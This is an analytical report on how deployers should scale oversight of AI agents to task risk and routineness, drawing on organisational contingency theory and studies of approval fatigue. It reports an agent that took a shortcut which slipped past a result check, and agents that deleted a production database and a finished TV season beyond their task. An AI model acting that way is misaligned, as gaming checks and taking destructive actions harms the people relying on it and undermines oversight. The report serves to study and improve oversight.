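# Matching the oversight of AI agents to the kind of task they do

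## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. A chatbot drafts a reply to a customer for a person to send, while an agent can look up the order, send the reply and pay the refund. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on one. Organisations now give agents work that employees used to do and, as with new staff, have to decide which parts of the work someone should check, when, and how closely.

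An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. A language model turns the goal into a plan, and the software around the model carries out the plan by calling tools. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents therefore delegate discretion, the freedom to decide how to do the work, along with the work itself. An agent can misread the goal, plan badly or misuse a tool, and an early mistake carries into every later step.

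The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and is responsible for what it does. The EU's AI Act uses the term slightly more broadly, for any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (Recital 13). Often another company developed the model, so the deployer has little say in how it was built, but the deployer decides what the agent may access and who checks its work.

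### One firm, three tasks

Take an invented firm that sells coffee machines online and has put one agent to work on three tasks.

The first is assigning invoices to accounts. About 300 supplier invoices arrive each day. The agent reads each one and records it in the firm's books under a heading such as freight, packaging, repairs or rent. Nearly all of them resemble earlier invoices and are covered by the bookkeepers' written rules. An invoice under the wrong heading distorts a cost report, but a bookkeeper can move it with one correcting entry if somebody notices the mistake.

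The agent also handles about 80 customer refund requests a day. Customers write that a grinder arrived cracked, a machine failed after fourteen months, or a parcel never came. The agent reads the message and the order history, applies the refund policy, and pays or declines. The policy settles most cases. The rest need judgement because the claim is two days late, the photograph is unclear, or the same customer has claimed three times this year. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the firm can apologise and pay later, but it seldom recovers money paid on a fraudulent claim.

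The agent also changes the production database, the live store of orders, stock and customer details that the website reads and writes all day. (Engineers call the system customers use "production" and a copy for tests "staging".) A few times a week an engineer asks the agent to add a field, merge duplicate customer records, or move old orders elsewhere, and the agent writes and runs the commands. The changes are rarely alike, and nobody has a full list of what else in the firm depends on a given table. One wrong command can delete records or stop sales. The firm keeps backups, but restoring one takes hours and loses every order placed since the backup ran.

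### Oversight before, during and after the work

Oversight is everything people or automated checks do to direct, watch, stop or correct an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This report's wider sense also includes software that blocks a command while no person is watching.

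Before an agent starts, the deployer can limit which files and services it can reach, set a budget, and give it instructions. Passi and Singh call this kind of oversight "steering". The coffee-machine firm, for example, could issue its agent a payment login that cannot pay out more than $200. During the work, a person or a program can monitor the agent, or the agent can pause for approval before a particular action. Afterwards, somebody can audit the results and the record of how the agent reached them.

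*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run in much the same way, into specification, action and inspection, and argues that people should put more of their effort into the first and last stages. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each action would use up the time she hoped to save, while occasional checks of broad patterns would be too coarse to protect the different confidences she owes to students, collaborators and journalists. She therefore has to set out beforehand what the agent may do and when it must consult her.

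When an action cannot be undone, a check works as a control only if it happens before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after the action has been committed as "notification rather than control". A weekly audit of refunds can still reveal that the agent has been overpaying, and the firm can correct the policy. But if the agent has permanently deleted a customer table, the audit can only identify what was lost.

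The form of oversight is the kind of check a deployer uses, such as limits on permissions, approval before an action, monitoring during the work, or audit afterwards. Oversight intensity is how much checking a task gets, which depends on the share of actions checked, how closely they are checked, and how much power the checker has to stop them. A deployer can change one without changing the other. For example, a firm could audit twenty of a month's 6,000 invoices or all of them, and the form would still be an audit. Similarly, two supervisors may both approve refunds, but one who opens the order history and looks at the customer's photograph checks far more closely than one who sees only an amount and a yes/no button.

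A case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how much close oversight matters. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance, and anyone checking only the result would have accepted it. The researchers found the shortcut when they went back through the agent's steps.

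A reviewer may have formal power to stop an agent's action but be unable to use it in practice. Passi and Singh ask deployers to assign oversight only when the reviewer has the time, training, authority and subject knowledge to intervene. They warn that a reviewer without these is there mainly to take the blame.

### What checking costs

Overseeing an agent most obviously takes reviewers' time, and the records that agents leave can be surprisingly long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to answer a trivia question about which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone who wanted to retrace how they reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

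Checking also causes delay. When every file change and command needs approval, as under the original settings of Anthropic's coding agent, a user "can't kick off a large task and walk away", according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. At the coffee-machine firm, a refund request that arrives at midnight would wait for the morning shift. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the main reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works on its own.

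The attention that oversight takes is harder to budget for. Reviewers who approve nearly every request gradually stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described paying less attention as the permission requests became familiar. Close review is also tiring in itself. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, reported by Fortune (2026), workers whose AI tasks needed a high level of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The results are self-reported, and people with heavy oversight duties may simply have harder jobs, so the survey cannot show that the checking caused the strain.

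### Approving everything, approving nothing

If the firm has a person approve every action, reviewing invoices at two minutes each and refunds at six takes eighteen hours a day. That is more than two full-time employees' work, not counting time spent checking the database. The firm might accept that workload if the reviews made the agent's actions safe.

Asking a person to approve each action probably would not stop most dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after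 fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to support a switch to automated checks, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. However, these caveats make it harder to explain why the refusal rate fell during the session than why it was low overall.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a fixed supply that each request uses up. In a simulation with 125 agent actions, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for a set number of requests and then got steadily worse. When that number was 25, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. These rates are high because Turan chose mostly hard cases. The result also follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and no human reviewers took part. The simulation therefore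 shows how reviewing every action could backfire, but not the point at which more review would start to do harm with real people.

The requests that matter are rare. The command to delete the customer table might reach the firm's reviewer late in the afternoon, after about three hundred courier bills. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models were irreversible, though its own model classified the actions and the sample leans heavily towards software work. Even so, a reviewer who has to approve every action is likely to spend most of the day on ones that someone could have reversed later.

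Suppose the firm doesn't require approval for anything the agent does and sets no other limits. This might work for a while with invoices, since the errors accumulate in the books, where the bookkeepers can fix them when they find them. Refunds are riskier. If the agent misreads one clause of the policy, it repeats the mistake with every customer the clause covers, and the firm pays out money each time.

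When an agent can change a database, a single action may be enough to cause serious harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, but that volume held the live data, and the backups attached to it appeared to be deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the process didn't require anyone to confirm it. The company's founder described thirty hours of disruption before the hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from separate disaster backups.

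A person watching the agent's activity could hardly have stepped in within nine seconds. A required confirmation or narrower permissions might have stopped the deletion. Railway's chief executive said the agent held an access token with full permissions and had used an old route into the system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. PocketOS was also lucky in its provider. In another case, Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season, and that the show could not air.

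Current guidance therefore falls between the two extremes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 specialists contributed, includes a companion report on managing agents. The report treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps, and recommends that deployers adjust how much they intervene to the risk, reversibility and complexity of the action. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Anthropic made automated checks the default but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Following this advice, the firm would have a person approve risky database changes and would leave most invoices to a later audit. Refunds are less clear, because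 the sums are small but the cases vary and the money is hard to recover.

The worse the harm and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the case for a check. According to contingency theory, a body of research on organisations begun in the 1950s, control also works best when it fits the task. It is less obvious whether control should vary with task uncertainty (the gap between the information a task requires and the information available before it starts) and routineness (the degree to which a task has few exceptions and known ways of handling them), and if so, in which direction. The firm could supervise database changes most closely because they are the least predictable, so the agent is most likely to go wrong there. Or it could supervise the invoices most closely, because a checker knows what a correct entry looks like, whereas nobody can prescribe the steps of a job when the right steps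 only become clear along the way. Practice so far is closer to the second approach. In Anthropic's data, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, though Anthropic suspects that this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

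## What contingency theory says about tasks and control

Contingency theory is fairly clear that predictable work suits rules and close supervision, and that unpredictable work calls for giving discretion to whoever does it. The theorists reached this conclusion by studying people in factories, shops, hospitals and laboratories. Their reasons matter as much as the conclusion, since some of them depend on the worker being human.

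Contingency theorists gave up earlier management writers' search for principles that would suit every organisation. One such principle, which Perrow (1973) recalls in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, was that a manager should supervise about six people. Many contingency theorists thought that an organisation's structure and controls should fit, above all, the kind of work it does. They often called this its "technology", meaning any way of turning inputs into results. A hospital's technology in this sense includes diagnosis and nursing as well as its machines.

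### Production methods and styles of management

In the 1950s the industrial sociologist Joan Woodward surveyed manufacturing firms in south-east Essex, and published the first results in a pamphlet, *Management and Technology* (1958). She compared how many levels of management the firms had, how many people each supervisor oversaw, how clearly the firms defined duties, and how much they communicated in writing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Woodward, Joan*, differences in technology accounted for many of the differences in structure. Her scale of technologies ran from unit and small-batch production (a single scientific instrument made to order), through large-batch and mass production (cars), to continuous process production (oil refining). A first-line supervisor oversaw about 23 people in unit production, 48 in mass production and 15 in process production, so no single number would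 have worked as a rule for all three.

Woodward also found that firms organised according to the logic of their technology did better on a set of economic measures, as Orlikowski (2010) reports in *Technology and organization*. *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations* (Perrow, 2010) turns the finding into a rule of thumb that routine processes allowed central control and nonroutine ones required decentralisation. Perrow admits that this is crude. An oil refinery runs more predictably than a car factory, yet Woodward found that refineries and small workshops both tended to have flexible management, while strict job definitions and written orders were most common in mass production. One explanation is that the refinery's equipment does the routine work and the remaining staff deal with faults, so their task is less routine than the plant's.

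Burns and Stalker (1961), in *The Management of Innovation*, made a similar argument about change. They studied British firms, many of them moving into electronics, and described two styles of management. In a mechanistic system, managers divide the work into specialised jobs, define each job's duties and methods precisely, and send instructions down a hierarchy in which only those at the top know the whole situation. In an organic system, people keep redefining their jobs as they work with others. They consult each other more than they give orders, and whoever knows most about the problem takes the lead.

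Burns and Stalker thought mechanistic management suited stable conditions because managers can write job descriptions without gaps or overlaps only if they know beforehand everything the firm will have to do. They can know this if the task has stayed the same for years. When the technology or the market keeps changing, problems come up that belong to nobody's job, and people pass them around. A design engineer told Burns and Stalker that after designers handed a design over to production, faults nobody had suspected came back months later through a salesperson or a production worker. By then the designers had moved on, and they treated each fault as "an annoyance caused by that particular person".

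Organic management has drawbacks too. Managers often felt anxious because they did not know exactly what others expected of them, and many wanted this defined more clearly. The hierarchy also loses much of its power to monitor people. Burns and Stalker argue that shared beliefs about the firm's aims make up for this loss, with people's commitment approaching that of a professional scientist. They did not think either system was better in general. They found no reason for a firm in stable conditions to abandon mechanistic management, and noted that one firm may use both.

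### How tasks depend on one another

The sociologist James D. Thompson put uncertainty at the centre of the theory in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He argued that organisations try to shield their core work from uncertainty. For example, a factory keeps a warehouse of parts so that a late delivery doesn't stop the line. In *Reducing Uncertainty* (1999), Kamps and Pólos restate part of the book in formal logic and derive this claim as a theorem from Thompson's assumptions about organisations.

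Some of the uncertainty in a job comes from other people's jobs. Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Two branches of a bank have pooled interdependence because they seldom deal with each other, but both draw on the bank's money and reputation, and either branch can damage them. Workers on an assembly line have sequential interdependence because one cannot fit the door until another has finished the frame. A surgeon and an anaesthetist have reciprocal interdependence because the surgeon's next move depends on what the anaesthetist reports, and the anaesthetist's depends on what the surgeon has just done.

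Each kind of interdependence has its own method of coordination. Standard rules are enough for the bank branches, since each can follow them without consulting the other. The assembly line also needs a plan or schedule. The operating team has to coordinate by mutual adjustment, meaning its members exchange information and change course while they work. Mutual adjustment takes the most communication and the most decisions, which explains a proposition from the book that Nickols (2019) includes in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*: organisations first put reciprocally dependent jobs together in small local groups with some autonomy, then group the sequentially dependent ones, and standardise where neither kind of dependence exists.

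Thompson expected the same pattern in an organisation's dealings with the outside world. A department whose environment is stable relies on rules. If the environment varies within a known range, the department can prepare several sets of rules and pick the right one. If the variation is large or unpredictable, somebody has to monitor events and plan a response, which Thompson concluded requires local units.

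Managers also judge a unit's work differently depending on how it is coordinated. Thompson expected that when nobody fully understands what causes good results, organisations would judge a unit by how well it plays its part in the whole. A unit coordinated by rules is judged on whether it follows them, one coordinated by a schedule on whether it fills its quota, and one coordinated by mutual adjustment on how much confidence neighbouring units have in it.

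### Exceptions and how people deal with them

The two parts of routineness, few exceptions and known ways of handling them, come from *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967) by Charles Perrow, whose later recollections of the field appear above. Perrow treated them as separate questions about a job. An exception is a case the usual way of working does not cover. It is analysable if there is a known method for resolving it, such as a calculation, a manual or a standard test. Otherwise the worker must rely on experience and judgement. Combining the two questions gives four kinds of work, each shown here with a human job.

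| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Exceptions can be analysed** | Routine: a payroll clerk repeats the same calculation each month, and the tax rules settle the odd case | Engineering: a structural engineer faces a different building each time but can calculate the loads |
| **Exceptions cannot be analysed** | Craft: a glassblower makes the same vase all week but works by feel when the glass behaves oddly | Nonroutine: a psychotherapist meets new problems constantly, and no procedure gives the right response |

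Perrow used the matrix to work out where discretion belongs. In routine work, the specialists who design the procedures can plan almost everything, so workers and their supervisors need little discretion. In nonroutine work, both specialists and supervisors need discretion, and they adjust to each other as results come in. A single scale from routine to nonroutine would miss the difference between the craft and engineering cells. A glassworks has to leave decisions to people on the workshop floor because the work depends on their hands-on knowledge, while an engineering firm can concentrate decisions among its specialists and have builders follow the drawings.

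Perrow and many of his contemporaries wrote about whole organisations. *Task Conceptions and Work Arrangements*, a technical report on organisational structure, criticises the assumption that an organisation has one technology. A hospital that employs psychotherapists also employs payroll clerks, and a control that suits one group may be wrong for the other. The matrix is more useful for classifying tasks than for classifying firms.

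### Uncertainty as missing information

Perrow's matrix sorts tasks but doesn't fully explain why predictability should affect how an organisation controls them. The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith supplied a mechanism in *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973). He originated the idea of task uncertainty as a gap between required and available information.

The information a task requires grows with the variety of products or services, the number of different specialists and resources involved, and the standard of performance. Uncertainty is the difference between the information required and the information the organisation already has, so it depends on the organisation as well as the task. Building a suspension bridge is much less uncertain for a company that has built ten than for one attempting its first.

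If managers had all the information beforehand, they could plan the whole job and leave people to carry out the plan. Somebody has to find out whatever the managers don't know and act on it during the work. The more uncertain the task, the more information people have to exchange during the work to reach a given standard. Galbraith argues that organizational structures differ mainly in how much of this information they can handle.

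An organisation starts with rules, which keep communication to a minimum by letting people respond to expected situations without asking anyone. Situations that the rules don't cover go up the hierarchy to a manager who can see more of the organisation. This combination takes little effort and handles many situations. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes an organisation that writes a fairly small set of rules for 90% of events and leaves the other 10% to managers' authority.

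The arrangement fails when exceptions become frequent. Each one takes a manager's time, and overwhelmed managers pass some of them to their own superiors, who have even less time for each case. Decisions arrive late and rest on a subordinate's summary of the facts. Galbraith argued that it is then more efficient to move the decision to where the information is. The organisation sets targets and lets employees choose how to meet them. It also relies more on hiring people with professional training, because the manager can no longer check each step.

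If exceptions still exceed what managers can handle, the organisation has to reduce the amount of information it needs or increase the amount it can process. Galbraith gave two ways of doing each. To need less information, the organisation can allow slack, such as longer deadlines, bigger budgets or more stock, so that fewer problems require an immediate decision. It can also create self-contained units, each with all the people and equipment it needs to settle problems without asking other departments. To process more, it can invest in information systems that bring managers fuller and more frequent reports, or build lateral relations, in which people from different departments deal with each other directly instead of going through their superiors.

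All four require money or effort. Slack ties up resources, self-contained units duplicate specialists, information systems are expensive, and lateral relations take up people's time in meetings. Galbraith pointed out that an organisation that chooses none of them still gets slack, because it misses deadlines and goes over budget.

### Watching the work, measuring the result, relying on values

Galbraith explained why decisions move down to the people doing uncertain work. The organisation then has to make sure that those people use their discretion well. According to Ouchi, a manager who wants to control work has to measure either the worker's behaviour or its results. Behaviour control requires knowing which steps lead to the desired result, while outcome control requires being able to measure that result.

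| | Managers know which steps work | Managers don't know which steps work |
|---|---|---|
| **They can measure results** | Behaviour or outcome control: the Apollo moon programme | Outcome control: a women's fashion boutique |
| **They cannot measure results well** | Behaviour control: a tin-can plant | Clan control: a research laboratory |

A manager at the tin-can plant who sees every person and machine follow the prescribed steps knows, without looking at the cans, that they are being made properly. Nobody can write such steps for choosing dresses that will sell, but the boutique's owner can measure how fast each buyer's stock sold, how much the leftovers had to be marked down and what profit the stock made.

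Both kinds of control were possible for Apollo, because engineers could specify each step of the flight and everyone could see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi says that in this position, an organisation should choose the cheaper one. A single failure would have been so expensive that it was cheaper to have hundreds of ground controllers watch every step. This is the only example in which the size of the possible harm decides how closely people watch. The two questions in the matrix concern what a manager can know and measure, so their answers don't depend on how dangerous the task is.

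Neither kind of measurement works in the research laboratory. No set of rules produces discoveries, and the value of a discovery may not be clear for fifty years. The company therefore controls the work largely through the people it chooses. It recruits scientists whose long training has given them the values it wants, and it maintains customs, such as seminars and publication, that reward those values. Ouchi calls this kind of control a clan.

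Clans also exist outside laboratories. Ouchi spent two years working with a company's parts division, where about 1,400 people ran the warehouse. Foremen could watch the packers and check each one's output at the end of the day. A foreman's own work was subtler and harder to judge, so a warehouse manager could save a lot of checking by promoting only workers who were committed to the company's aims. In Ouchi's account, people who work together must either trust one another or monitor one another closely, and most organisations do some of each.

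Measuring the wrong thing can be worse than measuring nothing. Ouchi warns that controls built on imprecise measurements tend to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". A laboratory that paid scientists by the number of experiments they run would get many quick experiments. Close monitoring can also offend people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what the rules require and need still more supervision.

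Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, restated Ouchi's matrix in terms of task programmability (how far someone can specify the right behaviour in advance) and outcome measurability, and combined it with agency theory, the economics of delegating work. In Ouchi's matrix, the task determines what a manager can see, but in Eisenhardt's version a manager can also buy information through reports, accounting systems or an extra layer of supervisors. A firm can therefore use behaviour control even for complex work if it is willing to pay for enough information about what people are doing.

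Agency theory also accounts for luck. A salesperson on commission loses income in a recession, however hard they work. Most people dislike that risk, so the employer has to pay them extra to bear it. Although outcome control looks better when nobody can say how the job should be done, behaviour control looks better when the results depend heavily on chance. A survey of 54 shops supported both predictions, though support for the one about luck was weaker.

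### A claims handler's job in all three frameworks

Most of the claims that a household insurance claims handler deals with are for things like burst pipes and stolen bicycles. The handler checks that the policy covers the loss, asks for photographs or receipts, and pays. In Perrow's terms, this part of the job is routine. But a crack in a wall might come from sinking ground, which the policy covers, or from bad building work, which it doesn't. A surveyor can find out which by known methods, so the exception is analysable, and a job made up mainly of varied cases like this would belong in the engineering cell. When a customer reports losing a ring and has no receipt, the handler has to decide whether to believe the customer, and there is no reliable method for that.

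Suppose eight handlers share a supervisor and each handles fifteen claims a day, for a total of 120. If the rules settle 90% of them, twelve go to the supervisor. At twenty minutes each, they take four hours, which she can manage. Then a storm damages thousands of roofs of a kind the rules do not cover. Even if the handlers still process only 120 claims a day, a quarter of them may now be exceptions. Those thirty claims would take ten hours of the supervisor's time each day, so a queue builds up.

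The company can use any of Galbraith's four remedies. It could tell customers to expect a longer wait, which Galbraith calls slack. It could make the work self-contained by giving each handler a district, a surveyor and authority to settle claims up to £5,000. It could build a better information system that shows the supervisor what similar repairs have cost, so that she decides faster. Or it could have handlers phone the surveyors and fraud specialists directly, which is a lateral relation. Three months later the company knows what these roofs cost to repair and writes a rule for them. The claims are the same as before, but most are no longer exceptions because the company now has the information it lacked.

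In Ouchi's matrix, the right form of control depends on what the company can check. For a burst pipe, the company knows the right steps, so an auditor can compare the handler's file with the procedure. Results are harder to judge. The company can measure a handler's speed and average payout, but a handler who refuses valid claims will score well on both. Behaviour control therefore suits the burst pipes. For the lost ring, the company cannot prescribe the steps to a sound judgement or verify the answer afterwards, so it has to give such claims to experienced handlers whose honesty and judgement it trusts.

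The storm claims show that the frameworks are not interchangeable, because a task can lack information without lacking a method. The claims were uncertain in Galbraith's sense, since the company lacked facts about the roofs. But it knew how to inspect a roof and price a repair, so an auditor could have checked the handlers' steps throughout. When the method is known, the argument for discretion depends on delay and overload, so faster reporting or more supervisors would weaken it. Extra supervisors would have no standard to check against if there were no method, as with the ring.

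### Rules for routine work, discretion for uncertain work

All these theorists favour rules and close supervision for routine work, because managers lose little by deciding in advance what should happen and a checker can easily see when someone breaks a rule. For uncertain work they favour discretion. The person doing the job has information that the manager lacks, and sending it up the hierarchy takes time. The manager may also not know which steps are right, and then has to control the work by measuring results, if they can be measured well enough, or by choosing and training people well.

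"Close supervision" here means that the worker has few choices and departures from the rule are easy to detect. It does not necessarily require many supervisors. In Woodward's mass-production firms each supervisor had about 48 people, because machines and procedures controlled much of the work. The theory favors discretion for uncertain work because step-by-step supervision would be slow, expensive or uninformed, which may be true even when the work is very dangerous. A firm that follows the theory without considering harm could therefore supervise an agent that handles invoices more closely than one that works on its database.

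The prescription also assumes that workers accept direction. Ouchi argues that control through rules and managers needs a shared norm of reciprocity, so that people feel they owe honest work for honest pay, and a shared belief that superiors have the right to give orders and check on the work. Clan control also needs broad agreement on values. Those values take a long time to acquire, and Ouchi thinks a clan copes badly with high turnover. An organisation that relies on a clan therefore assumes that its people will stay and that their values will remain fairly constant.

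Agency theory assumes that workers' interests differ from their employer's. It assumes that workers prefer to put in less effort and bear less risk, and that they respond to pay and the prospect of promotion. Eisenhardt points out that if workers and employers wanted the same things, employers would not need to measure behaviour or results to keep control. According to Thompson's propositions, as collected by Nickols, people with discretion also tend to report their successes and hide evidence of failure, and when they have more work than they can do, they pick the tasks that will improve their scores.

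Thompson also expected people to avoid discretion when they think they know too little for the uncertainty they face, or when they believe a mistake would be serious. This may frustrate managers, but it makes discretion safer, because workers tend to ask for help when a wrong decision would do the most damage. The first step in Galbraith's account depends on similar behavior, since rules and hierarchy work together only if workers notice when a case falls outside the rules and pass it up. If a claims handler mistakes an unusual claim for an ordinary one, the supervisor never hears of it, even if she has plenty of time. These theorists were writing about people, so whether AI agents share these traits is a separate question.

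## Does fitting structure and discretion to the task improve performance?

Researchers have good evidence that organisations with different tasks adopt different structures, but weaker evidence that organisations perform better when their structure fits the task. Still, giving people more discretion does seem to help most when their work is uncertain. Deployers of AI agents need the claim about performance to be true, because if firms write more rules for invoices than for database changes purely out of habit, they have no reason to copy those firms.

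### Three meanings of fit

Researchers have tested contingency theory in different ways because they have meant different things by "fit". Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, sorted these meanings into selection, interaction and systems approaches. To illustrate all three, suppose some insurance claims departments handle mostly routine losses, such as burst pipes and stolen bicycles, while others handle mostly disputed or unusual ones.

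The selection approach assumes that organisations with unsuitable structures either change or fail, so most of the survivors already fit their tasks. A researcher could therefore confirm it by showing that departments with more unusual claims give their handlers more discretion, without measuring performance. Van de Ven and Drazin list more than a dozen studies of this kind, including Perrow's, and note that none of them showed whether the structures were effective.

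In the interaction approach, the effect of a structure on performance depends on the task. For example, more discretion might let each handler of unusual claims settle ten more a week but make no difference to handlers of burst-pipe claims. To confirm an interaction like this, a researcher has to measure the task, the structure and the performance, and show that the gain from discretion differs between tasks. If discretion added five claims a week in every department, it would be good management whatever the task, and contingency theory would not be needed to explain the gain.

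In the systems approach, researchers examine all the features of a structure together. A department might give its handlers of unusual claims wide discretion and still do badly because it hires beginners or never lets them talk to the surveyors. The researchers work out an ideal combination of features for each level of task uncertainty, then check whether departments further from their ideal perform worse.

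Early tests mostly failed to support the interaction approach. Van de Ven and Drazin describe a study by Mohr of 144 work units in 13 local health departments, which tested something close to how tightly people should supervise a task. Mohr expected autocratic supervision to work best for routine work and democratic supervision for nonroutine work, but the style of supervision mattered more than whether it matched the work. Pennings found no benefit from matching in 40 branches of a brokerage firm. Tushman found more support in about 40 research and development projects, where high performers communicated more when their tasks were complex and low performers did not. But when the environment was changing, the successful projects had more centralised communication, the opposite of what Tushman had predicted.

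### A test in employment offices

In *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, Drazin and Van de Ven (1984) tried all three approaches on the same data. They studied 629 work units in 60 offices in California and Wisconsin that ran public programmes such as job placement and unemployment insurance. A unit was a supervisor and everyone who reported to them. Staff and supervisors answered questionnaires about how difficult and varied their work was, how their unit was organised and how satisfied they were. Efficiency, measured as output per full-time position, came from office records.

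The theory they tested covered eleven features of a unit. It made the usual prediction that, as uncertainty rises, the best units rely less on procedures and move decisions from supervisors to employees. These units should also have more expert staff, more communication and more conflict, and settle conflict by confronting it instead of avoiding it or appealing to authority.

The selection approach did well. Units with more uncertain tasks had fewer standard procedures and more expert staff, but their employees had only slightly more discretion. The regressions that Drazin and Van de Ven report imply that task uncertainty had a correlation of about −0.42 with standardisation, 0.49 with expertise and only 0.16 with discretion, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Their explanation is that the state organisation set procedures and job qualifications for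 each type of work, while each unit's own people decided how to share out decisions.

Only one of the 22 interaction tests, one for each pairing of a feature with a measure of performance, was significant. It concerned settling conflicts by authority, with satisfaction as the measure. Whether employees' discretion suited the task made no reliable difference to satisfaction or efficiency. Drazin and Van de Ven then measured how far each unit's structure was from the usual structure for its level of uncertainty. They counted four significant correlations with performance out of 22, but one was in the wrong direction and none was stronger than −0.18. This second method is flawed, as they acknowledge, because the usual structure may not be the best one.

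For the systems approach, they took the most efficient units at low, medium and high uncertainty and used each group's average scores as the ideal. The table shows seven of the eleven features. A score of 0 is the average across all units, and the last column gives the probability of seeing differences this large if the three groups were alike.

| Feature | Expected as uncertainty rises | Low | Medium | High | Probability |
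|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Falls | 0.45 | 0.09 | −0.48 | 0.0001 |
| Staff expertise | Rises | −0.22 | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.026 |
| Specialisation | Falls | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Supervisor's discretion | Falls | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.093 |
| Employees' discretion | Rises | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| Written communication | Rises | −0.34 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.025 |
| Spoken communication | Rises | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.060 |

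To measure a unit's misfit, Drazin and Van de Ven took the difference between its score and the ideal score on each of the eleven features, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. Units further from their ideal tended to be less efficient (a correlation of −0.25 across 230 units) and less satisfied (−0.14 across 473). The correlations hardly changed when they left out the top units used to set the ideal scores.

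Drazin and Van de Ven concluded that fit depends on the whole pattern, and that testing one feature at a time misses it. The result is real but small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the differences in efficiency. It also supports the theory less directly than it seems to, because the ideals came from the data and do not entirely agree with the theory. Specialisation was highest where it should have been lowest under the theory, and the differences in employees' discretion could easily be due to chance. They also do not report comparing their three ideals with a single ideal for all units, so inefficient units may have differed from efficient ones in ways that had little to do with the task.

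Gresov used data on 529 units in 60 employment-security offices to study why misfit happens. Earlier studies usually looked at one circumstance at a time, such as task uncertainty. Gresov also looked at dependence, and found that units whose circumstances called for different designs were more likely to have an unsuitable design and to perform worse. A claims team might face this problem if its own work were predictable enough for fixed rules but it had to keep adjusting to surveyors whose work was not. The finding suggests that some misfits are hard to avoid, because no design suits everything the unit has to deal with. However, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because Gresov obtained the data from Van de Ven.

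### How closely structure follows the task

Other studies also find that structure tends to follow the task. Van de Ven and Drazin describe research by Dewar and Werbel in which departments with more routine technology had more formal rules, with a correlation of 0.52. Dewar and Werbel found no sign that matching rules to technology improved performance.

Results across the field have varied widely, and researchers commonly attribute this to different definitions of technology or differences in organisation size. Miller, Glick and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding Technology-Structure Relationships*, tested these explanations with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Neither factor generally affected the relationship between technology and structure, nor did industrial sector or how professionalised the staff were. The relationship did vary with whether a sample mixed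 several industries and with the size of the units researchers compared. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how researchers chose their samples, which makes it less damaging to the theory.

A more recent meta-analysis raises a different doubt, about whether the features that Burns and Stalker grouped together as mechanistic or organic management still occur together. Wagner's *Dimensional research on organization structure* examined 346 correlations from 155 publications, covering features such as written rules, standard procedures, specialised jobs, levels of hierarchy and decentralised decisions. The average correlation among the features was 0.24 in work published up to 1997 and 0.04 in work published since. For example, the correlation between specialised jobs and levels of hierarchy fell from 0.50 to 0.16.

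The overall average exaggerates the change because decentralisation, which was never closely tied to rules and procedures, is involved in about two thirds of the newer correlations but just over half of the older ones. Several of the other links are weaker than they were but still positive. The correlation between standard procedures and decentralisation has strengthened from almost zero to −0.31, meaning that organisations with more standard procedures now tend to have more centralised decisions, though this is based on only five samples.

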